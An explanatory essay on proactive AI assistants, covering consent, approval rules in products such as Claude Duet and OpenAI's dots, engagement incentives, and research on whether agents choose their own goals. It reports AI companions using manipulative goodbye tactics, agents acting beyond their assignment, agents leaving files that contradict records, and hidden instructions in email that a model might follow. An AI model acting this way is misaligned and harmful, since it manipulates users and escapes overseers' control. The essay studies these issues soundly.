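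The agent made other mistakes because it did not account for how people used their documents. It treated old drafts as current, and one morning a team of developers found a series of comments about contradictions that were only differences between versions. It tagged a vice president in 16 separate engineering bugs. When an employee said in a chat that a poster was coming along well, the agent posted a link to it before the employee was ready to share it. All of these messages were relevant to something the team was doing, but relevance is a weak reason to speak, and Wang and colleagues found that their models spoke for the same reason.

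A remark from the agent could also stop people from helping. One participant said colleagues had stopped answering a request in the chat because the agent had reacted to it and they assumed somebody was dealing with it. The harm falls on the person who needed help, so a rule based only on the interruption to the reader would leave it out.

Qadri and colleagues found that interviewees' tolerance of the agent depended on how it was introduced. People who had helped decide on its use tended to treat its errors as part of an experiment, while one who felt that it had been "thrust upon us" resented its initiative from the start. Several wanted to give it more freedom gradually, as they came to trust it. One said, "if you don't trust it on reactivity, proactivity is very scary." One team gave the agent small tasks inside its own chat, as it would a new employee, because mistakes there were easy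 to fix. The study can't show what share of the agent's messages people wanted, because Qadri and colleagues chose interviewees with a range of opinions.

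## Consent, and contact that serves the sender

Suppose the man returned a suit he had bought for his interview because it didn't fit, and the shop promised to refund £120 within ten days. Two weeks later the money hasn't arrived, and his assistant could work this out from his email and bank account. A message about it would be useful at almost any hour. But he may never have agreed to let software read his bank statements, write to him unasked or deal with a shop in his name.

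### Three kinds of consent

Consent to be contacted covers who may write, about what, and through which channel. Consent to have data read covers what the system may look at to find something worth saying. Consent to action covers what it may change or send on the person's behalf. Someone can reasonably give any one of these without the others. When Pulse launched, Axios remarked that not everyone would want a chatbot that writes first, or one that draws on past chats. A product with a single on-off switch can't satisfy a person who has only one of these objections.

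Products tend to collect consent to contact all at once. Ortiz agreed to be contacted before she knew what the contact would be about, and her dot began sending her notices once she had set it up.

The settings for data and action give finer control. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes one option that makes ChatGPT ask before it reads an app or changes anything in it, and another that lets it read without asking. The man could therefore let it watch for the refund but not write to the shop.

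The limits of permission to read are harder to know. Disconnecting an app from Claude Duet stops new access but doesn't erase what Duet's memory already holds, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*. The man could disconnect his bank and still get a message about the refund a week later. People may also read what he thought only software would see. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, relayed interviews in which four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots said they had seen users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses.

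The man also cannot consent for everybody who writes to him. His inbox holds messages from friends and from the recruiter, who has no access to his assistant's settings. The UK's data protection regulator touched on this on 2 December 2026, when dots reached British subscribers. KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots* reports that the regulator had reminded OpenAI that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how dots use personal data. OpenAI agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme.

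### One refund, three depths

*Intervention depth* is how far a system may go unasked. The three levels that Oh and colleagues separate (prepare, suggest and carry out) would look like this for the refund:

| Depth | What the assistant does | Consent it needs | If the shop had in fact paid, to another card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Finds the receipt and drafts a complaint, but tells nobody | Reading | The draft is wasted |
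| Suggest | Tells the man the money is four days late and shows him the draft | Reading and contact | He spends a minute correcting it |
| Carry out | Sends the complaint | Reading and action | The shop gets a false complaint in his name |

Carrying out the task doesn't strictly require the man's consent to be contacted. If he had turned off unprompted messages but allowed actions, his assistant could write to the shop but not to him. That would be strange, and a sensible product would at least report what the assistant had done.

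The levels also differ in what he can undo, since he can delete a draft but can't unsend a complaint. xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, the manual for a rival agent, warns that an approval controls the proposed action and doesn't reverse completed work. The study by Oh and colleagues found that actions without permission also damage trust, and that later good behaviour only partly restores it.

For a forgotten refund, suggesting probably captures most of the benefit. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. Approving it is quick, and without the dot he might never have remembered the money.

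### What Duet and dots ask before acting

Both products let the model prepare work fairly freely and restrict what it can do with the result. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users define what a dot may do on its own. They can do this through Custom Rules, which can require approval for particular actions or block them, as Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, explains. The companies' accounts of their own rules compare as follows:

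| | Claude Duet | OpenAI's dots |
|---|---|---|
| Background work nobody asked for | Same approval rules as any other work | Read-only access to apps, so a dot can't send or change anything |
| Messages to other people | Approval for potentially sensitive ones | An automated check before a dot shares information; a Custom Rule can add approval |
| Payments | Approval every time | Approval for purchases |
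| Signing in to websites | Password goes from a form in the app to the browser, out of the model's reach | One approval, after which the dot stays signed in until the session expires |
| Off limits | Other people's accounts, trading securities, moving money between bank accounts | Changing passwords, and whatever the user blocks |

If Duet asked to send the man's complaint, he would see a card with the proposed action, the recipient and the text. Nothing the model reads can approve or reject the action on the card. An automated check outside the model doing the work also assesses whether the action matches what he wanted. The check is kept outside because the shop's email could contain hidden instructions, and a model that reads them might follow them.

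Duet's rules on private information would also affect the refund. Duet needs the user's explicit consent to share health or financial details, and an instruction to send them can count as consent. But Anthropic instructs Duet never to share a full bank account number, even when the user asks it to. If the shop said it needed the number to pay him, the man would have to send it himself.

More approvals don't necessarily make a product safer. Each request interrupts the user, and in a statement Pogorelec quotes, Anthropic worries that too many "teach people to tap through them". Anthropic had already met this problem in Claude Code. *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that programmers could not start a large task and walk away, because by default the tool asked before every command and file change, and that some turned the checks off altogether. Anthropic added a classifier, a model that sorts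 actions into acceptable and risky ones, to review each action before it runs, and it uses the same classifier in Duet.

OpenAI reduces the number of approval requests partly by keeping work the user didn't ask for read-only and by letting one approval stay in effect. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) notes that the user approves only the sign-in. If the man approves a login to the shop's website on Tuesday, the dot may still be signed in on Thursday, when he has forgotten about it. Other checks still apply to what it does there. Neither company's checks catch everything. In testing, Anthropic's Claude Code classifier missed about 17% of real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, according to the company's 2026 engineering post on auto mode. Anthropic also acknowledges that Duet's checks on outgoing messages may miss sensitive information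 or flag harmless messages, and OpenAI tells users to review important work.

Nearly all these rules concern action. No card gives the man a chance to say whether he wanted to hear about the refund, because by the time he sees one he has already been interrupted.

### The argument for leaving chat models reactive

One could conclude that an assistant should never write first at all:

1. A company gains from its users' attention.
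2. A system that may write first can be tuned to bring people back.
3. Users can't easily tell care from an attempt to retain them.
4. So the user should open each conversation.

The first premise depends on how the company makes money. A company that sells advertising earns more from every extra minute people spend on its product. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays the same whether a dot writes once a month or forty times, and OpenAI pays for the computing each conversation uses. OpenAI still has some reason to remind subscribers of the product, since people cancel subscriptions they don't use.

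Meta plans to take a cut of transactions made through Muse, which gives it a reason to encourage purchases rather than time spent. Keverenge describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a dot detects that its user is working through dinner and suggests two food deliveries, with prices. The same message would be partly an advertisement if it came from a company that took a share of the order. OpenAI's business model could also change. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* reports that Altman told reporters at the launch to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday". If that product is free, OpenAI will need another source of revenue to fund it.

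There is direct evidence for the second premise. In July 2025, Business Insider described leaked guidelines for training chatbots made with Meta's AI Studio to follow up on old conversations unprompted. According to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the guidelines said the project would be useful to people and would also improve "re-engagement and user retention". In a sample message, a character called The Maestro of Movie Magic offered recommendations for the user's next movie night. Meta confirmed to TechCrunch that it was testing such messages, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged*.

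The Decoder reports that Meta's guidelines let a bot write first only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and only once. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds that the bot would stop if the person ignored the message. These limits are much stricter than a simple engagement target would produce. But they apply to each bot, so someone who had sent five messages to each of ten bots could get ten follow-ups in a fortnight unless Meta also capped the total. The five-message rule serves both the user and Meta, because the people most likely to welcome a follow-up are also the easiest to bring back. The reports cover the guidelines and a test, but not how people responded.

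Tuning a system for return visits could be as simple as changing one number. In the earlier example of the interruption rule, the benefit *B* was 10, the harm *C* was 2 and the interruption *I* was 1, so the system wrote when the probability that the person wanted the message was above 0.25. Suppose the company also counts a gain *R* for each message, because it brings the person back whether or not they wanted it. The rule becomes

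*p* > (*C* + *I* − *R*) / (*B* + *C*)

If *R* is 2, the threshold falls to 1/12 (about 0.08), and up to 11 in 12 of the messages just above it will be unwanted. If *R* is 3, the threshold is zero and the system writes whenever it can. None of these messages has to contain a lie or an appeal to guilt.

### Holding on at goodbye

Researchers have measured emotional pressure most directly in companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play a human user who chatted with a companion and then said goodbye. Two coders sorted the apps' replies into six tactics, and two of the researchers reviewed the replies for manipulation. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others pressed the user with questions or hinted at something the user would miss by leaving.

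Together, six popular apps responded to roughly two in five of 1,200 farewells with one of these tactics. One of the six, the wellness app Flourish, never used them, so a companion app doesn't have to work this way. In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies increased engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained this increase better than enjoyment did. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would leave the app, which suggests that they may eventually hurt the company.

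The two-in-five figure comes from replies to a simulated user, and real people say goodbye in more varied ways. The 14-fold increase is the largest effect and probably starts from a low base, since few people write much after a goodbye. Still, the experiments show that wording alone can keep people in a conversation they meant to end.

But goodbye tactics are replies to the user, who has just written "I have to go". A rule that the user must open each conversation would still allow all of these tactics, so the study supports the suspicion behind the argument better than it supports the conclusion. It does give some reason to think first messages could be worse, because a person can escape a reply that tries to keep them talking by closing the app, whereas an unprompted message reaches them after they have closed it.

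### Replies to the argument

The third premise is mostly true of a single message. "How did it go?" reads the same whether a developer tuned the system to help the man or to raise the number of daily users. But some messages give a hint. "Your refund is four days late, and here is a draft" is useful even if he never opens the app, while "I noticed something about your refund" makes him open it to find out more. A company or an outside researcher with access could tell much more than he can by looking at many messages.

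The usual reply to the conclusion is to let people opt in, which works best when they opt in to a purpose. The man could agree to hear about money he is owed but not about movie nights. Agreeing to "proactive help" would make it much less clear which messages he wants. Defaults can also weaken the choice. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, dots become available to staff in organisations that use ChatGPT unless an administrator opts out, though each employee still has to create one.

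Limits on frequency reduce the harm even if the company's motives are bad. Meta's *Messenger Platform and IG Messaging API policy* already sets a similar limit for businesses, which have 24 hours after most user actions to send ordinary messages, including promotions. Separate rules cover other kinds of message. Meta's own chatbots had 14 days. A crude limit can backfire, though, because an assistant allowed two messages a day can't report a cancelled train if it has already sent two restaurant tips. Urgent warnings would need their own allowance, defined narrowly enough to exclude messages like restaurant tips.

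A company could also measure how much its messages help people instead of how often people return to the app. Suppose it finds 2,000 people with late refunds who have agreed to such a test, and randomly sends a message to half of them. If 700 of the people who got the message have their money a month later, compared with 550 of the rest, the messages recovered about 150 refunds. This method would be unethical for fraud warnings, because it would withhold them from half the people.

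That limit points to the argument's main weakness, which is its assumption that silence does no harm. If the assistant knows about the refund and has to wait for the man to ask, he may lose £120. People usually think their bank should mention a suspicious payment without waiting for them to call. On the other hand, Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* asked how often anyone wants a language model to contact them first, and called Pulse "a new feed to scroll". The argument for silence is convincing for a companion whose maker earns more the longer people stay, but weak for an assistant that somebody pays to watch their bills. A better conclusion would be that a system should stay silent until the user has chosen what it may write about.

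### What the labs' documents and the law require

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave. Since late 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec has said that models should act within an agreed scope of autonomy and control side effects. It also says they should respect users' ties to other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, holds actions nobody asked for to a higher standard than requested ones, but says Claude should volunteer information a person would probably want. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, and says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is.

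By these standards, a model could tell the man about his refund but shouldn't say that it missed him. However, the documents mainly govern the model's output, so a product manager can double the number of heartbeats, or have the harness send a fixed "We haven't talked in a while", without the model breaking any of its principles.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, and New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, require companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires them to notify users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. California requires such a notice if a reasonable person could be misled. For users the operator knows are minors, California also requires a reminder every three hours to take a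 break, and measures against sexually explicit material.

Neither law regulates who may write first. New York's includes "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" in its definition of a companion but doesn't forbid them. An earlier draft of California's bill would have restricted features that encourage excessive engagement, but legislators removed that part before it passed. Washington State's HB 2225 was more direct. As introduced in early 2026, it listed prompting a minor to return for emotional support or companionship among the manipulative techniques that operators would have to prevent.

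These rules probably wouldn't apply to an assistant that only follows up on refunds. California's law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general assistant that asks about both a late refund and a bad interview is harder to classify.

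## Can a system choose its own goals?

Rules about contact and approval don't determine what an assistant works on. Suppose the man from the earlier examples grew up in Sardinia, and his family still write to him in Sardinian, in which the model makes many mistakes. He has told his assistant only to "be useful". During its background calls, the assistant starts compiling a word list from his family's emails and testing itself on them every night. Nobody asked for this, so one might say the assistant has chosen its own goal, but that phrase can mean several things, some much more ordinary than others.

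### Four senses of choosing

| What the system chooses | Example | What somebody had already supplied |
|---|---|---|
| When to act | It sets a timer to ask about the interview on Wednesday evening | The task, and a harness that accepts timers |
| A step towards a given goal | Told to help him prepare, it reads the employer's annual report | The goal |
| A new goal under a broad instruction | Told to be useful, it starts learning Sardinian | A direction that would suit hundreds of goals |
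| An aim nobody gave | It keeps studying Sardinian although it has learned that this does him no good | Nothing that accounts for the aim |

A step toward a goal differs from a new goal only in degree. If the man had asked for help with his mother's letters, learning Sardinian would be an obvious step. The instruction "Be useful" fits Sardinian lessons, sorting his photographs and checking his pension equally well, so it doesn't determine which of them the model takes up.

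In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi separated executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. His later commentary in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (2012), edited by Duch, Tan and Franklin, contrasts a system guided by "its own internal motives" with one that carries out orders and has some freedom only over timing and means. He says the first kind of system has goal autonomy. Choosing when to act and choosing which steps to take are both forms of executive autonomy by this standard. The Sardinian lessons go somewhat further, but they still follow an instruction.

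Castelfranchi also argues that autonomy is relational, meaning that a system is autonomous from somebody and with respect to something. The assistant may choose the lessons independently of the man but still depend on the company that trained it, since its training may be why it chooses language study over his photographs.

### The word list and the forgotten project

A developer can test what the lessons depend on by changing what the man tells the system. If he writes "only deal with my bills" and the lessons stop, they depended on the instruction to "be useful". If he mentions that his family have switched to Italian and the lessons stop, they were meant to help him. If they continue in both cases, the system may have an aim nobody gave it, but the developer should first check the notes for an old line that says "study Sardinian every night".

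Suppose a man asks his assistant in May to find the ship on which his grandfather emigrated to Argentina, then forgets about the request within a week. In November the assistant is still searching passenger lists. A stored task and a timer are enough to produce this apparent determination. The model chooses when and where to search, but the goal is still the one the man gave it.

Whether it should still be searching is harder to say. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, defines goal adoption, in which one agent takes on another's goal:

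Goal-adopt(*x*, *y*, *p*) = R-Goal(*x*, *p*, Bel(*x*, Goal(*y*, *p*)))

In words, *x* has the goal *p* relative to its belief that *y* has the goal *p*, and keeps the goal only as long as it believes this. An assistant that had adopted the search in this sense would drop it if it learned that the man no longer cared. The task-list entry "find the grandfather's ship" has no such condition, so an assistant working from it could keep searching for years. At eight cents a call, as in the heartbeat example, one check a day for six months would cost about $14 before any real research.

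The man may still want the project even if he has forgotten it, and he might be delighted to hear about the ship in November. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes delegated work that continues until it is achieved, blocked, unsafe, outside the agent's authority or "no longer worth pursuing under the available information". The first four conditions don't apply to the search, and only the man has the information the assistant needs to judge the fifth.

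### From daily plans to self-made lessons

Developers have used several methods to build systems that choose goals. *Generative Agents*, by Park and colleagues (2023), is an early example that used a language model. It simulated a small town of 25 characters, each of which began with a short description of its job, habits and relationships. Software stored each character's observations as dated notes. To plan a character's day, the software prompted the model with the description and a summary of the previous day to produce a rough outline in five to eight parts. The model then divided the outline into hours, and the hours into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes.

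The model also rated the importance of each new note from 1 to 10. When the ratings of recent notes added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the software prompted the model to reflect. The model proposed three broad questions about the recent notes, the software searched the notes for each question, and the model wrote down conclusions. The software saved these as new notes, which could change later plans. In the best-known episode, a café owner invited 12 other characters to a Valentine's Day party, and five came. The researchers had given her the goal of holding a party, so the model chose only the steps.

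Voyager, which Wang and colleagues also presented in 2023, chose its tasks too. It used GPT-4 to play the computer game Minecraft. Its harness gave the model a list of the character's possessions, its surroundings, and the tasks it had completed or failed, and prompted it to suggest a suitable next task. If the character had a fishing rod and was beside a river, the task might be "catch a fish". The model wrote a program for the task, ran it, and revised it using the error messages. Another call to the model checked whether the task had succeeded. Voyager saved successful programs in a library for reuse, and moved on to another task after four failed rounds. The prompt set the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible.

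*Autotelic* agents are an older idea from robotics and reinforcement learning. The word combines the Greek for "self" and "end". Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use it for agents that generate their own goals and their own learning signals. They define a goal as a pair, *g* = (*z*, *R*), where *z* is a compact description of the goal and *R* is a function that measures progress towards it. In outline, such an agent repeats five steps:

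1. Generate or select a goal.
2. Try to reach it.
3. Score the attempt with *R*.
4. Adjust the weights so that successful behaviour becomes more likely.
5. Update the estimate of which goals are worth practising.

The last step needs some measure of worth, and one candidate is novelty. For instance, an agent could get a reward of 1/√*n* for reaching a situation for the *n*th time. Colas and colleagues class novelty as a reward for gaining knowledge and reserve the term "autotelic" for agents that seek control over their surroundings. Novelty also has a well-known weakness. An agent might watch a screen of random static forever, because the static is always new.

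Learning progress avoids this, because nobody gets better at predicting static. It is the improvement that practice will bring:

LP(*g*) = *P*ₜ₊ₖ(*g*) − *P*ₜ(*g*)

where *P*ₜ(*g*) is the probability of reaching goal *g* after *t* attempts at goals of any kind, and *k* is the number of further attempts, made at *g*. The agent can't know its future success rate, so it uses recent change as a substitute:

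ALP(*g*) = |*C*ₜ(*g*) − *C*ₜ₋ₙ(*g*)|

*C* is the agent's estimate of its success rate now and *n* updates ago. The formula uses the absolute value so that forgetting counts too, which sends the agent back to a skill it is losing. If the man's assistant worked this way, and practised each goal in proportion to its progress, its nights might look like this:

| Goal | Success before | Success now | Progress | Share of practice |
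|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise English emails | 98% | 98% | 0 | 0% |
| Translate his mother's emails | 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 80% |
| Write Sardinian verse | 5% | 10% | 0.05 | 20% |
| Predict lottery numbers | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The assistant would take up Sardinian without anyone mentioning the language, because it is the subject in which practice currently helps most.

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a small language model with 248 million weights. Its goals came from a text game about picking things up and growing plants and animals. Of 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible with the objects available, and only about 25 involved growing a carnivore, the hardest kind. Testing the agent on every goal to measure progress would have been too slow, so the researchers trained a second copy of the model to predict its success rate. Similar goals get similar predictions,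 so one attempt informs many estimates. The agent chose all its goals at random at first, and eventually a fifth of them, because it can't detect progress on a goal it never tries. After 500,000 attempts it succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category. No other method did this without experts first sorting the goals into groups.

A system can choose goals that no person listed one by one. But in *MAGELLAN*, Gaven and colleagues supplied the collection of possible goals and decided that learning fast was what mattered. The system therefore fits the category of new goals under a broad instruction, although its instruction is a formula.

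Newer agents often replace the formula with a prompt. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) proposes a task if the user gives none, and may modify or replace one the user gives. Its system prompt encourages curiosity. *GenericAgent* (2026) has a trigger that fires every six minutes. If no tasks are waiting, the model plans some and scores them from 1 to 10 for usefulness and innovation. Prompting takes much less computation than half a million attempts, but it assumes that language models and people pick out similar things as interesting. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), the one direct comparison here, found that the two choose goals differently.

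### Eighteen agents with nothing to do

To see what models do without even a broad instruction, Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, ran the experiments in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* He used six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, with three runs each. A run lasted ten cycles. At the end of each cycle the model wrote a note to itself, and the harness immediately called it again with that note and its history. A human operator normally wrote only in reply to the agent's messages. The 18 runs followed three patterns:

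| Pattern | Runs | Models | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out projects | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) | Designed a search algorithm inspired by ants, wrote code it couldn't run, and found four bugs by thinking it through |
| Experimenting on itself | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) | Predicted its own first action in the next cycle, wrongly |
| Philosophising about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Grok 4 (1), Claude Sonnet 4 (1) | Asked whether it remained the same thing from cycle to cycle |

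The agents also initiated contact, as this report defines it, by writing to the operator first. They did so an average of 0.7 times per run for o3 and up to 8.3 times for Sonnet 4.

The prompt in the experiment told each agent that it was "designed for continuous exploration", that it existed in cycles, and that it "must proactively choose what to explore". Szeider's (2026) claim in the lecture *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* that, with no task, goal or audience, "whatever emerges comes from the model" is therefore too strong. The loop kept the agents going, and the prompt led them to explore. An agent that has just read about its own cycles and memories, and has no files or outside world to look into, is also an obvious subject for itself. The operator's replies sometimes encouraged this. When one Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator told it that it was there to show what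 emerges when an agent is free to investigate.

GPT-5 made plans and Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy even though both received the same prompt, so the difference probably comes from the models. Szeider's paper attributes the patterns to training data. The sampling temperatures, between 0 and 0.2, reduce randomness and may have exaggerated how consistent each model was. But Grok 4, which ran at 0, was the only model to show all three patterns.

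Informal repeats also found habits specific to a model. In *AI Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, the software developer changkun repeatedly gave agents a clean computer and no goal. Claude always built Conway's Game of Life, a classic programming exercise, and OpenAI's Codex always built a to-do app. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) reports more variety in the AI Village, a long-running public experiment. When the organisers told its agents to pick their own goals, they chose projects including generative art and news digests.

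*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), the closest large-scale follow-up, had very different results. It placed ten models, most of them small, in simulated public offices, such as a hospital planning its wards, with prompts like "Do what you want." The files contained work to do, including reviews awaiting a decision. Of 1,800 runs without a task, 80.3% ended at the time or turn limit with no file written. The agents mostly read and reread the records. Only 18.7% of runs produced something or set a task, compared with 86.0% when the prompt asked for a short summary.

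In 32.4% of the runs without a task, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, but the harness gave it no way to ask a user for one. If it had, the agent might have initiated contact in some of the runs where it was inactive.

Sonnet 4 took part in both experiments. It filled all three of Szeider's runs with experiments and philosophy, but produced an artifact or a task of its own in only 32.2% of its runs in Kozachek and Srivastava's offices. The experiments differed, and Kozachek and Srivastava would have counted much of the philosophising in Szeider's runs as idleness. Still, much of what looked like spontaneous activity seems to depend on a prompt that demands it and a harness that supports it.

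### Thirty hours on an island

More recent models can be much more active. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on separate copies of a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent spent 30 hours there. Software sent it the word "Begin", then a message to continue whenever it stopped. Every hour the island and the agent's context were reset, but its notes remained.

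The agents built towers, climbed hills and invented versions of bowling and basketball. One drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, consulting its list of earlier figures to avoid repeating itself. Another checked its record of 50 juggling catches, found that the cube had never left its hands, and cancelled the record. When prompted to continue, some replied with a single full stop and did nothing for a while.

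The agents learned from these activities. The researchers later gave them tasks they had not known about and compared them with 13 agents new to the island. When asked to put as many objects as possible on the highest point, the experienced agents placed 10.3 on average and the newcomers 3.5. Six agents had discovered that throwing a block in mid-jump sends it much higher, which the island's designers didn't know. When the researchers erased this technique from one agent's notes, that agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the peak, up from 60 seconds.

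The agents' instructions included a persona: "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." This encouraged the agents to do something, without specifying what. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without the persona and with a shorter prompt. This is a suitable control for studying what an agent does with its time, but not for whether it would start at all.

### Does silence mean having no goals?

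A chat assistant's silence can look like evidence about its goals:

1. A system with goals of its own would sometimes act on them without a request.
2. A chat model never acts without a request.
3. So a chat model has no goals of its own.

Castelfranchi points out that agents don't pursue all their goals, which is a reason to doubt the first premise. A person can just hope for something, or leave it to somebody else. An agent does nothing if its goal is already satisfied, and a prisoner who wants to go home may never get the chance to try. The comparison with a prisoner is imperfect because the prisoner goes on wanting to leave, while nothing happens in a model between calls. If a model has goals, they are tendencies that appear only when it runs.

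The second premise is true of a plain chat window, but only because of the harness, as Szeider's runs illustrate. The conclusion could still be correct, but a model's silence is weak evidence for it.

An agent can start things unasked without having goals of its own. An alarm clock is a simple example. The assistant looking for the grandfather's ship is a better one, because its behaviour is varied and sensible but its goal is still the man's.

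A defender of the converse could reply that people also get goals from outside. Castelfranchi lists goals that are inborn or designed, learned, adopted from others, and worked out by reasoning. If an outside origin disqualified a goal, a person's hunger wouldn't be their own. This reply is convincing, so tracing a goal to a prompt or to training doesn't settle whether it is the system's own. That depends on whether the goal survives a change of instructions, and whether the system gives up something else for it or would refuse an order because of it.

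By that test, the philosophy in Opus 4.1's three runs is a slightly better candidate for a self-chosen goal than the Sardinian lessons are, because the prompt never asked for philosophy. But three short runs with one prompt are weak evidence, and Kozachek and Srivastava found that a model's behaviour changed with the prompt's wording.

Asking the model wouldn't settle the question either. In a later experiment, Szeider gave four models an impossible task and had them rate how unpleasant it was from 1 to 7. A tool that only announced that it had restored their balance lowered the ratings by an average of 1.17 points. Since an announcement alone can change what models report about their state, their reports about their goals deserve similar caution.

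### When the next step is unwelcome

The practical concern remains whether or not a system can choose its own goals, because a sensible step towards an assigned goal can be as unwelcome as a goal nobody assigned. A system helping a man learn a language, for example, might email his mother because she is a native speaker and her address is in his inbox. In August 2026 the evaluation group METR described OpenAI agents that had acted well outside their assignment. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) raises a longer-term concern. It calls the curiosity built into today's systems "synthetic" and warns that a system with a genuine interest in its activities might pursue useless ones or escape human control.

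One response is to limit the task. The man could write, "Learn enough Sardinian to translate my mother's emails, spend no more than $5 and write to nobody." Approval rules can enforce the ban on writing to people. For freer exploration, Cloos and colleagues recommend closed, fully recorded environments like their island. But a narrow task loses some of the benefit of initiative, because the man has to think of the Sardinian task himself. It also doesn't guarantee careful work. When Kozachek and Srivastava asked for a summary of the files, the system read the office's records first in only half the runs.

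Another reply is to have someone or something other than the agent review its work. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues that agents which grade their own work accept analysis and activity as progress while nothing changes in the world. It proposes a separate evaluator that checks outside evidence, such as a database, instead of the agent's account. In the Sardinian lessons, the evaluator would test translations against ones the man has confirmed and ignore the length of the word list. Such checks matter more when a system acts on its own initiative. In the simulated offices, when told to see what needed doing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 started work on a real problem in 87% of runs, far more than the other models, but in 35% of runs it also left a file that contradicted the records.

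The last safeguard is the ability to stop the system. None of Szeider's 18 agents tried to continue past the end of its session or asked for more powers. This is somewhat reassuring, but the runs were short and the agents had no way to act on the outside world. A stop button also helps only users who know that something is running. The man has forgotten the search for his grandfather's ship, so he will never press it. It would be better for the harness to end any project by default after about a month unless the user renews it. The assistant would then have a good reason to write first, to ask whether he wants it to keep looking for the ship.
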